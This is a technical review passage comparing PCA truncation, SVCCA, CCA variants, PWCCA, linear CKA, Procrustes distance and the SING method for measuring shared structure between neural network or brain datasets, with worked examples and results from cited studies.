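Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018), in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by Principal Component Analysis*, measured how much PCA harms a subsequent ICA on real data. They used 72-channel electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, from 14 people who each did 100 to 150 trials of a letter-memory task. They ran ICA on each person's full recording and on versions that PCA had reduced to 99%, 95% and 85% of the variance.

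They judged the components in three ways. They called a component dipolar if a single small current source in the head could explain at least 85% of its pattern on the scalp, which suggests it came from one patch of cortex or one muscle. To measure stability, they repeated the analysis 50 times on resampled data and checked whether the same components returned. They also counted the people in whom they could find two known rhythms, frontal midline theta (4 to 8 cycles per second) and left mu (9 to 11).

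A 95% cut lowered the mean number of dipolar components per person from 30 to 10 and the median stability from 90% to 76%. Even the 99% cut significantly reduced both the number of dipolar components and their stability. The rhythms also became harder to find:

| Variance kept before ICA | Directions kept (median) | People with frontal theta, of 14 | People with left mu, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
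| 100% | 71 | 11 | 8 |
| 99% | 21 | 6 | 7 |
| 95% | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 85% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Some of this happens because ICA can't return more components than the number of directions it receives, so a cut to eight directions was bound to leave few dipolar ones. The remaining components were more dipolar on average, with a median of over 90% after the harshest cut, compared with 80% without any cut. But the limit on the number of components doesn't explain why theta disappeared in five people after the 99% cut, because ICA still had about 21 directions and needed only one for theta.

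The lost components were not necessarily small, either. In one person, ICA found a mu component after the 99% cut but not after the 95% cut. That component accounted for more than 6% of the variance, even though the 95% cut removed only about 4% more of the variance than the 99% cut. One would expect this if the component overlapped with others, as $f$ does with $g$.

These numbers may not apply outside EEG. Brain tissue and skull blend the sources before they reach the electrodes, so the sources overlap heavily on the scalp. Artoni and colleagues also think that eye movements and other large artefacts dominate the first principal components, and that the brain usually has more active sources than the recording has channels. They accept that PCA might help where a few large sources have nearly perpendicular patterns and everything else is tiny noise. A layer's activations could resemble either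 situation, so the EEG counts can't predict what is lost by keeping 99% of their variance. The counts do show that discarding only 1% of the variance doesn't guarantee a small loss.

### Reducing two datasets separately or together

These experiments concern one dataset at a time. Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, simulated pairs of datasets to compare PCA on each with methods that use both at once. Their model is

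$$X=R_X+U_XV_X+PQ_X,\qquad Y=R_Y+U_YV_Y+PQ_Y.$$

Here $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are independent noise, $U_X$ and $U_Y$ hold the private signals, and $P$ holds the shared signal, which is the same in both datasets. The matrices $V$ and $Q$ spread the signals at random over 1,000 variables in each. The number of samples ranged from 100 to 3,000.

The main alternative to PCA was regularised CCA, which replaces $\Sigma_{XX}$ in the whitening step by $(1-c)\,\Sigma_{XX}+cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and does the same for $\Sigma_{YY}$. The simulations used $c=0.1$, which limits how much whitening magnifies directions of almost zero variance. Abdelaleem and colleagues fitted each method on one set of samples, measured the correlation it recovered on another, and subtracted the correlation that random matrices of the same size would produce. The table gives the results for one shared signal, including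 the case of many private signals described earlier.

| Private signals per dataset | Dimensions kept | PCA | Regularised CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Misses the shared signal if the private one is stronger | Nearly perfect |
| 1 | 2 | Finds it at every strength | Nearly perfect |
| 30 | 1 | Misses it even if it is about as strong as the private ones | Nearly perfect |
| 30 | 30 | Finds some weaker signals, with much lower accuracy | Finds it at every strength, less accurately |
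| 30 | 31 | Finds it at every strength, still far from perfectly | Finds it at every strength, less accurately |

In the first row, more samples do not help PCA. The private signal has the larger variance, so PCA ranks it first even when it estimates the variances accurately. Ordinary CCA failed only when it had too few samples. It recovered nothing from 300, which is fewer than the number of variables, and was nearly perfect with 3,000.

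PCA does about as well as regularised CCA if the shared signals are stronger than the private ones. It also does about as well once it keeps enough dimensions for all the private and shared signals together, which is the number that worked best in the simulation by Song and colleagues. Regularised CCA did no worse than PCA in any case. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the difference to PCA having more unknowns to estimate from the same samples. The cross-covariance depends only on how the shared signals spread over the variables, but each dataset's own covariance also depends on the private signals.

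They found a similar pattern in pairs of handwritten digit images. Both images in a pair showed the same digit, rotated and rescaled in one and covered with a cloudy background in the other. Regularised CCA captured the shared digit in fewer dimensions than PCA did at all three sample sizes, from 1,000 to about 56,000.

They advise avoiding PCA whenever the aim is to find what two datasets share. But the simulations are weaker evidence against using PCA in SVCCA than that advice suggests, because a "weak" signal in this model is weak only compared with the private signals. Strength is measured per variable, and the signal is spread over 1,000 variables. A shared signal with a tenth of the noise variance in each variable has about 100 times the noise variance along its own direction, so it ranks among the top 31 directions. If the 30 private signals are each as strong as the noise, those 31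 directions hold just under 97% of the total variance. With ample data, a 99% cut would keep roughly 690 directions, including the shared one. The simulations are therefore evidence against keeping a small fixed number of directions, such as Ecco's default of 20. A 99% cut on the same data would mostly bring back the chance correlations that truncation is meant to reduce.

The model's noise also rules out features like the one in the three-direction example. If a shared signal has no more variance along its direction than the noise, its canonical correlation can't exceed 0.5, so low-variance features in such data are always poorly matched. Without such noise, two trained networks can agree perfectly along a direction of tiny variance.

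Later theory supports joint methods over separate ones. *Better Together* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2025) uses random matrix theory to find when a shared signal becomes detectable. Both the cross-covariance and the covariance of the two datasets placed side by side always reveal the signal with fewer samples than either dataset's own covariance. *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices* (2025) considers running PCA on each dataset and then correlating the results, and finds that the cross-covariance can sometimes expose a signal that neither PCA would detect. It also notes that full CCA is not a simple fix, because whitening with estimated covariances adds noise of its own.

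### Shared directions in trained encoders

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that image networks and language models share strongly correlated features that hold little of the variance. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, they fed medical scans to the image networks and the matching written reports to the language models. On chest CT scans, the best-matched pair of directions had a correlation of 0.87, but all the shared directions together held between 0.5% and 10.5% of the variance of the image features, depending on the networks. On chest radiographs, the shared directions held 2% to 3.5%.

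Sun and colleagues then changed the variance of only the shared directions. They were testing a method that matches images to texts without known pairs, by comparing distances within each set. It had worked on one collection of everyday photographs and failed on four other datasets. When they stretched the shared directions eightfold and corrected the signs of some directions, the method worked on all four, although the canonical correlations stayed essentially the same. When they shrank the shared directions to a quarter, it failed on the photographs. In real network features, as in the algebra, how much two networks share is therefore separate from how much variance the shared part holds.

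This does not show that a 99% cut would have lost anything. Sun and colleagues kept only the leading 64 principal components of each network before running CCA, so every shared direction they found lay within those components. A scan and a report also have less in common than two networks' responses to the same image. *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) tested different numbers of PCA dimensions and found stable results until the number fell to about five, so in those datasets the leading directions held most of what mattered.

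Keeping more directions raises the number of inputs needed to detect a shared feature. Solved for the number of inputs, the detection threshold in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review is $d(1+1/r)$, where $d$ is the number of directions kept in each network and $r$ is the squared canonical correlation. Sun and colleagues tested this theory on network features, which are far from Gaussian, and its predictions of the squared sample correlations had a median error of 0.016 over 2,550 settings with CT data. By this formula, detecting a feature with a true correlation of 0.5 takes 1,000 independent inputs if PCA keeps 200 directions, and 20,480 if CCA uses all 4,096. A researcher who can run 50,000 independent inputs through both networks could therefore detect such a feature without dropping any directions, wherever it ranks by variance.

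## Weighting directions by variance instead of cutting them

A similarity score can avoid the all-or-nothing effect of a 99% variance cut by keeping every direction and giving more weight to those with more variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance and ridge-regularised CCA all do this, but they differ a lot in how steeply the weight falls as variance decreases.

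### Why variance may matter

Kornblith and colleagues make the main argument for taking variance into account. They think it is a mistake to leave it out, as full CCA does, because variance affects training. If training stops early, or the network has more parameters than it needs, the solution depends on the scale of the input. They also take the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, as a sign that scale matters. Rotating the input, by contrast, has no effect on training in the linear case. They therefore want a score that stays the same if the activations are rotated or all multiplied by one number, but changes if some directions are stretched more than others.

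They add that a direction's scale is consistent across networks and useful. The distances between examples depend mostly on the large principal components, and are similar in networks that started from different random weights. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, relies on such distances and works well. This is good evidence that high-variance directions hold useful information, but it doesn't show whether low-variance ones do too.

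Kornblith and colleagues also tested directly which principal components two networks share. They took each principal component $u$ of one network's activations, as a list of values over the inputs, and multiplied it by $YY^\top$ from a second network. If the second network contains the same component, the result should point the same way as $u$. This held mainly for the largest components. In the layer before the output, it held for about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

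However, multiplying by $YY^\top$ magnifies any overlap with high-variance directions, so the experiment can make a low-variance shared direction look private. Suppose $u$ has a correlation of 0.99 with a direction of variance 0.5 in the second network and a correlation of 0.1 with a direction of variance 90. The cosine between $u$ and $YY^\top u$ is then only 0.15, although the second network contains almost all of $u$.

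### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept CCA and changed only the average. Let $h_i$ be the first network's values along its $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to length one, and let $x_j$ be the activations of its $j$-th neuron. Then

$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\left|h_i^\top x_j\right|.$$

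A canonical direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity of many neurons. The weights come from only one network, so swapping the networks can change the score.

The idea of weighting directions came from studying how networks change during training. Morcos and colleagues compared a layer at many points during training with its final state, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after accuracy had levelled off. They also compared the layer at an early point with the midpoint of training. The 100 directions that matched best stayed stable afterwards, while the 100 that matched worst soon lost their correlation. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise that the network didn't need.

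But an unstable direction can still have high variance. The weights also assume that directions accounting for more of the activations matter more. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, in which two networks shared between 20 and 199 dimensions of signal and the rest was private noise. As the noise took up more dimensions, the plain average fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA fell least. In every run the noise had a smaller magnitude than the signal, which they justified by the success of pruning small weights from networks. The test therefore assumed that shared signal has higher variance than noise, which is the point in dispute. When they compared networks trained on real labels with networks that had memorised random ones, they also removed low-variance directions before weighting the rest.

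The same assumption appears in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), which describes PWCCA as more faithful than SVCCA because PWCCA gives less weight to "noisy, low-variance components".

Kornblith and colleagues found that squaring both the correlations and the products inside $\alpha_i$ turns PWCCA into the $R^2$ of a linear regression, which is the share of the first network's variance that the second network's activations can explain. A shared feature with 0.5% of that variance can then add at most 0.005 to the score.

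### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

For centred activations, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}
=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal components of the two networks, each a unit-length vector of values over the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are their variances. The mean squared canonical correlation is the unweighted sum of the same terms $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$, divided by the width of the narrower layer. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA with added variance terms. CKA weights a perfectly shared direction in proportion to the product of its variances in the two networks, so a direction with a tenth of another's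 variance in each network counts a hundredth as much.

The Procrustes distance measures how close a rotation or reflection can bring one set of activations to the other. For layers of equal width,

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If both matrices first receive a total squared length of one, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ serves as a similarity between 0 and 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains the difference from CKA: Procrustes adds up the singular values of the cross-covariance, while CKA adds up their squares. A shared direction with a tenth of another's variance therefore counts a tenth as much under Procrustes.

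### Ridge CCA, from CCA to CKA

Ridge CCA is the regularised CCA of the earlier simulations in a slightly different form. It whitens with $\Sigma_{XX}+\kappa I$ and $\Sigma_{YY}+\kappa I$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty. A principal direction with variance $\lambda$ then ends up with a variance of

$$w=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa},$$

which is close to 1 if $\lambda$ is far above the penalty and close to $\lambda/\kappa$ if it is far below. The penalty acts as a soft cutoff.

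Kornblith and colleagues used this to connect CCA with CKA. They replaced the variances in the CKA formula by these weights:

$$S(\kappa)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_i\,w'_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j'^2}}.$$

With no penalty, all the weights equal 1, and for layers of equal width $S$ is the mean squared canonical correlation. As the penalty grows without limit, the weights become proportional to the variances, the factor $1/\kappa$ cancels, and $S$ becomes linear CKA. If the penalty grows for only one network, a slightly different normalisation gives linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues thought the family less useful for exploring networks because it requires choosing a penalty. Choosing it by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the score depend on the sample size.

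### The three-direction example again

In the earlier example, each network has directions with variances of 90, 9.5 and 0.5, and the two networks share only the last. The table gives each score for that case and for the opposite case, where the networks share the two highest-variance directions but not the third.

| Score | Only the smallest direction shared | All but the smallest shared |
|---|---|---|
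| Full CCA, mean correlation | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge CCA, $S(\kappa)$ with penalty 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| PWCCA | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Linear CKA | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |

The PWCCA figures assume that each neuron lies along one of the three directions. Rotating the neurons can change PWCCA but not the other scores, though here PWCCA would stay close to these values.

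All the weighted scores keep the shared feature, but most give it so little weight that a reader would call the networks unrelated. In the last column, CKA makes networks that disagree completely about one feature look identical. PWCCA distorts the comparison least because it weights the correlations only after CCA has found them. The correlation of 1 therefore still appears in the full list of correlations, which a single CKA score doesn't provide.

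Ridge CCA can keep a low-variance shared feature, but only if the penalty is well below the feature's variance, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance. For a shared feature with variance 0.5, a penalty of 0.05 lowers the canonical correlation from 1 to 0.91. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.5, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.05.

Sampling makes the problem worse for CKA. If one shuffles the rows of one matrix, the average CKA is

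$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{XX}\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}}{(n-1)\,\lVert\Sigma_{XX}\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_{YY}\rVert_F}.$$

With 10,000 inputs, this chance level is 0.00012 in the example, four times the shared feature's contribution of 0.00003. Bringing the chance level down to match that contribution takes about 40,000 inputs. For full CCA with the same 10,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation is 0.33 and its chance level is 0.0003.

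Large private directions can hide shared features of any size. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way, and considered penalising their similarity to an existing network. They calculated that if a network copied the old solution and added irrelevant activity of very large variance, CKA would fall to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the copied solution and $n$ the number of inputs. The network could then escape the penalty without changing its solution. They instead chose linear regression from the new network to the old one, which still gives a perfect score in this case, and noted that CCA would also prevent this escape.

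### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on a task with a known answer. They trained ten networks with the same architecture, starting from different random weights, then took a layer from one and checked whether the most similar layer in another was the corresponding one. They used ten-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the output layer, and the encoders of Transformers trained to translate English into German. In the Transformers, they recorded activations at four places in each of 12 sublayers.

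| Score | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct (range over four places) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

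On the convolutional networks, CKA matched layers almost perfectly. PWCCA and full CCA did no better than guessing, which would be right 11% of the time with nine layers to choose from. SVCCA did not reveal the order of the layers at any threshold tested. These results did much to establish CKA as the standard score.

The Transformer results are less one-sided. PWCCA and the mean squared canonical correlation both beat linear CKA at three of the four places. One possible reason is that all the Transformer layers have the same width, so the chance level is the same for every pair. In the convolutional network, if each channel at each image position counts as a neuron, the first two layers have 16,384 neurons each and later ones have far fewer. With 50,000 training images, the chance level for mean squared correlation is then about 0.33 for any pair that includes one of the first two layers,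 compared with 0.08 for two layers of 4,096 neurons. CCA may therefore have matched the convolutional network's layers partly by width.

Scale clearly helped at the fourth place. After normalising its activations, each sublayer multiplies each channel by a learned factor. This can't affect CCA, whose accuracy did not change, but linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The networks had evidently learned similar scales, as we would expect from Kornblith and colleagues' argument.

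A score can match layers perfectly by comparing only a few high-variance directions, as long as those differ from layer to layer, so success at matching layers is not evidence that a score detects everything two layers share.

### Deleting directions and changing seeds

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a good similarity score should change when a layer loses directions it needs, but change little when the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights, changes. They tested PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

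The deletion test removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original layer. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two networks with different seeds, measured by the same score. The test also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining directions. With all directions kept, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

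| Score | Share of directions deleted when the change became detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

When CKA first detected a change, only about 23 of the 768 directions were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The last column of the three-direction table shows the same situation, with two sets of activations that differ only in their small directions. The percentages are shares of directions, not of variance, so they don't show what would happen if PCA kept 99% of the variance.

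PWCCA did badly at matching layers between models with different seeds. Ding and colleagues compared layers within one BERT model and between models with different seeds, averaging over five pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of the other. By CKA, the two models' layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. By Procrustes distance, they were closer to each other only when compared with layers four or five apart in the same model.

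One explanation, which Ding and colleagues suggest, is that PWCCA gives too much weight to noise from the starting weights. They also found that some differences between seeds affect how models behave, and a score that ignored the seed would miss these. They tested 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed of their final training stage. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

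They therefore measured how well each score tracked differences in behaviour. In each collection of models or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between distance from the reference and loss of accuracy.

| What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
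| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Final-stage seed | Misleading sentences | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds of both stages | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds of both stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA was best at tracking changes between layers, and PWCCA was best at tracking deleted directions and the misleading sentences. Procrustes distance was always close to the better of the two, so Ding and colleagues recommended it. No score predicted the last two kinds of behaviour well. On image networks, CKA and Procrustes performed about equally, and PWCCA was unusable because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

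Ding and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple case, in which two layers have the same principal components but different singular values. The Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the singular values. All CCA-based distances are zero, however much the singular values differ. CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest singular values dominate it.

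### What later work found

More recent experiments confirm that CKA can miss low-variance directions that matter. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random numbers and adjusted them until they scored as highly similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, a decoder was worse at reading the details of the monkeys' task from the adjusted numbers than from the real recordings, even when CKA was close to 1. On a simplified dataset with two principal components, raising CKA captured the lower-variance component only at very high scores, while raising the Procrustes score captured it much earlier. When the two components had equal variance, CKA captured both.

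This agrees with the algebra. If the networks in the three-direction example shared only the largest direction, CKA would still be 0.989 and Procrustes similarity 0.90. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if CKA is close to 1, ridge regression can predict one network well from the other, but that good prediction does not guarantee a high CKA. Good prediction here means explaining most of the variance, so a low-variance feature can still be missing.

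A low CKA is also hard to interpret. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, removed only the leading principal component from a set of activations, and their CKA with the original fell to 0.27. By the formula above, that component would have had about 93% of the sum of squared variances. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports training a language model to have low CKA while barely changing its predictions. Researchers therefore often need a baseline for a CKA score. *Erased, but Not Gone* uses ten networks retrained without the data that a model is supposed to forget. On images from the forgotten class, another network retrained this way had an average CKA of only 0.80 with those ten, so 0.80 is about as high as one should expect there.

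The bias doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA overstated agreement in a higher-level visual area and understated it in early visual areas, where activity spreads over more dimensions. But across brain regions, CKA's scores still had a 0.91 correlation with those of a method based on distances between pairs of inputs.

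PWCCA has done better in later tests than its trouble with seeds would suggest. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) measured how strongly the layers of six speech models relate to speech sounds, words and meanings, and compared the results with performance on tasks such as speech recognition. PWCCA followed performance most reliably. CKA stayed below 0.4 for sounds and words and below 0.2 for meanings, so it was hard to tell when a score was high. Procrustes similarity with meanings was close to zero in every layer and sometimes negative, which should be impossible. These tests compared a network with labels or word attributes, not with another network. PWCCA, SVCCA at various thresholds and plain averages over several canonical correlations all gave similar trends across layers, so the advantage probably came from CCA and not from the weighting.

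*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 similarity scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Its six tests include whether a score can tell apart networks trained on different labels, whether it can recognise networks that rely on shortcuts in the data, and whether it falls as layers get further apart. None of the tests measures which scores find a low-variance feature planted in two networks.

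In language models, the more pressing problem is often that a few high-variance directions dominate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with a few extremely large activations, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components can account for 50% to 90% of a middle layer's variance. CKA makes this more extreme because it squares the variances. In the Pythia-160M layers that one component dominates, that component has about 99% or more of the sum of squared variances, so CKA between two such layers would mostly compare a single direction from each.

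Some researchers therefore remove the largest directions first. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five neurons with the highest variance before computing CKA. *LastOPD* (2026) repeats its CKA analysis without the 1% of channels with the largest average activations, after finding that the largest channel in each of five models was 32 to 83 times the median. SVCCA removes the smallest directions instead, but removing the largest can also lose a feature that the two networks share.

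## The SING method: choosing directions by non-Gaussianity

Full CCA ignores variance, while SVCCA and CKA favour high-variance directions. Simultaneous non-Gaussian component analysis (SING) selects components by how non-Gaussian their distributions are, so a component with little variance can still rank first. Benjamin Risk and Irina Gaynanova developed it for brain scans in *Simultaneous Non-Gaussian Component Analysis (SING) for Data Integration in Neuroimaging* (2021). SING extends ICA, which applies the same criterion to a single dataset.

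### Skewness, kurtosis and ICA

Skewness and excess kurtosis measure how far a list of values departs from a bell curve. If $s_1,\dots,s_p$ have mean zero and variance one,

$$\text{skewness}=\frac1p\sum_j s_j^3,\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=\frac1p\sum_j s_j^4-3.$$

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the long tail is on the right. The 3 is the average fourth power of a Gaussian variable, so a Gaussian has zero excess kurtosis. Excess kurtosis is positive if most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far away, and negative for flat or two-peaked distributions. For example, a brain map that equals 1 at 1% of locations and 0 elsewhere has a skewness of 9.8 and an excess kurtosis of 95 after rescaling.

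ICA assumes that the observed variables $x$ are mixtures of independent sources, $x=Ms$, and estimates the sources without knowing $M$. Suppose two independent sources have the same distribution, with variance one. Mixing them with weights $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ keeps the variance at one. The mixture's skewness is $\cos^3\theta+\sin^3\theta$ times that of a source, and its excess kurtosis is $\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta$ times as large. For equal weights, these factors are 0.71 and 0.5. Mixtures are closer to Gaussian than their sources, so the most non-Gaussian directions are the sources. Risk and colleagues note that popular ICA methods search for such directions and don't test for independence directly.

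ICA algorithms usually whiten the data first. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so ICA has to find the right rotation from statistics other than variances and correlations, such as skewness and kurtosis. These statistics don't help with Gaussian sources, because every rotation of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance has the same distribution. Ordinary ICA therefore allows at most one Gaussian source. It also assumes as many sources as variables, and researchers usually meet this requirement by running PCA first.

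### Separating signal from Gaussian noise

Risk and colleagues' linear non-Gaussian component analysis (LNGCA) makes the PCA step unnecessary by including Gaussian noise in the model:

$$x=M_S\,s+M_N\,n.$$

If $x$ has $T$ variables, then $s$ contains $Q$ independent non-Gaussian components and $n$ contains the remaining $T-Q$ components, which are Gaussian. Risk and colleagues prove that the non-Gaussian components are unique up to order, sign and scale if $M_S$ and $M_N$ together form an invertible matrix. The Gaussian components are not unique, but the subspace that contains them is, as Jin, Risk and Matteson (2017) point out in *Optimization and Testing in Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*.

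A small example shows how this can recover a component that PCA would drop. Let $s$ be non-Gaussian and $n$ Gaussian, both with variance one, and let

$$x_1=s+10n,\qquad x_2=0.5s+10n.$$

The component $s$ contributes 0.6% of the total variance. PCA that retains 99% of the variance keeps only a direction close to $x_1+x_2$, which is nearly all noise. But $x_1-x_2$, which equals $0.5s$, is the most non-Gaussian direction, so LNGCA would find it.

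The recovery is exact because the noise fills only one of the two dimensions. If each variable also had its own independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5, no weighted sum would be free of noise, and the best one would have a correlation of only 0.58 with $s$. Scanners add error to every measurement, so brain data probably violate the assumption to some extent. Risk and Gaynanova treat the model as a useful approximation in that case and cite earlier simulations in which LNGCA could still beat PCA followed by ICA.

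### Scores and loadings in two datasets

SING takes two matrices whose rows are the same $n$ people. The columns might be brain locations in $X$ and pairs of brain regions in $Y$. It splits each matrix into joint, individual and Gaussian parts:

$$X=M_JD_xS_{Jx}+M_{Ix}S_{Ix}+M_{Nx}N_x,$$
$$Y=M_JD_yS_{Jy}+M_{Iy}S_{Iy}+M_{Ny}N_y.$$

Each column of $M_J$ holds one number per person, called a subject score, and each row of $S_{Jx}$ holds one number per brain location, called a loading. A joint component has the same scores in both datasets but its own loadings in each, so a person with a high score shows both patterns strongly. The diagonal matrices $D_x$ and $D_y$ set each joint component's size and sign in each dataset. The $I$ terms are non-Gaussian components found in only one dataset, and the $N$ terms are Gaussian noise.

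SING therefore measures agreement across people but non-Gaussianity across brain locations. For an activation matrix, this would mean agreement across inputs and non-Gaussianity across neurons. Measuring non-Gaussianity across locations suits brain maps, where a few small regions often have large values and most others are near zero. It also suits studies with far more locations than people, because each skewness and kurtosis is an average over tens of thousands of locations.

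### Fitting the model

The method has six steps:

1. Subtract the row and column means from each matrix. In real data, also rescale each column to variance one.
2. Whiten across people. With $\Sigma_x=XX^\top/p_x$, where $p_x$ is the number of columns, multiply $X$ by $L_x=\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$. This keeps all $n-1$ directions, however small their variance. Do the same for $Y$.
3. In each dataset separately, find perpendicular unit vectors $u$ that make the loadings $u^\top L_xX$ as non-Gaussian as possible. The corresponding scores are $m=L_x^{-1}u$.
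4. Match the scores across datasets. Pair the two columns with the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign, then remove them and repeat.
5. Use a permutation test to decide how many pairs are joint.
6. Fit both datasets again, with a penalty that pulls the scores of each joint pair together.

Step 3 measures non-Gaussianity by a version of the Jarque–Bera statistic,

$$f(s)=0.8\,(\text{skewness})^2+0.2\,(\text{excess kurtosis})^2.$$

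The statistic is zero for a Gaussian and rises for heavy-tailed and flat distributions. It is about 1,880 for the map with 1% of locations active, and almost all of that comes from kurtosis.

The permutation test shuffles the order of the people in one set of scores many times and records the closest match among all pairs of columns after each shuffle. A match in the original data counts as joint if fewer than, say, 1% of the shuffles produce a closer one. Comparing each match with the closest pair from each shuffle corrects for the number of pairs searched.

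The final fit minimises

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{r_x}f(u_{xl}^\top L_xX)-\sum_{l=1}^{r_y}f(u_{yl}^\top L_yY)+\rho\sum_{l=1}^{r_J}d(m_{xl},m_{yl}),$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the numbers of non-Gaussian components, $r_J$ is the number of joint ones and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared chordal distance $d$ compares the lines through two vectors and so ignores their length and sign. For scores with mean zero and correlation $r$,

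$$d=\left\lVert\frac{m_xm_x^\top}{\lVert m_x\rVert^2}-\frac{m_ym_y^\top}{\lVert m_y\rVert^2}\right\rVert_F^2=2(1-r^2),$$

which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated scores to 2 for uncorrelated ones. With $\rho=0$ the problem splits into two separate fits. The algorithm updates both datasets together and keeps the vectors $u$ perpendicular at every step. The objective has many local optima, so it starts from the matched solutions of the separate fits.

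Wang, Gaynanova and Risk (2023), who describe the method's R package in *singR*, recommend setting $\rho$ to a tenth of the joint components' total Jarque–Bera value. They warn that a very large penalty can make the loadings less accurate.

### The older pipeline

Risk and Gaynanova compare SING with two methods that begin with PCA. Joint ICA places the two datasets side by side, reduces the combined matrix with PCA and rotates the result with ICA. *Multimodal fNIRS–EEG sensor fusion*, a 2025 review, explains that joint ICA forces every component to have the same scores in both datasets. Multimodal CCA with joint ICA is more flexible, and its first two stages closely resemble SVCCA.

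| Task | Multimodal CCA with joint ICA | SING |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the data | PCA on each dataset keeps the directions of largest variance | Whitening keeps every direction |
| Link the datasets | CCA finds correlated scores among the directions kept | Matching and a permutation test link scores from separate non-Gaussian fits |
| Find the final components | Joint ICA rotates the CCA result | A penalised fit searches all directions again |
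| Handle unshared structure | It may enter the joint components | It has its own components |

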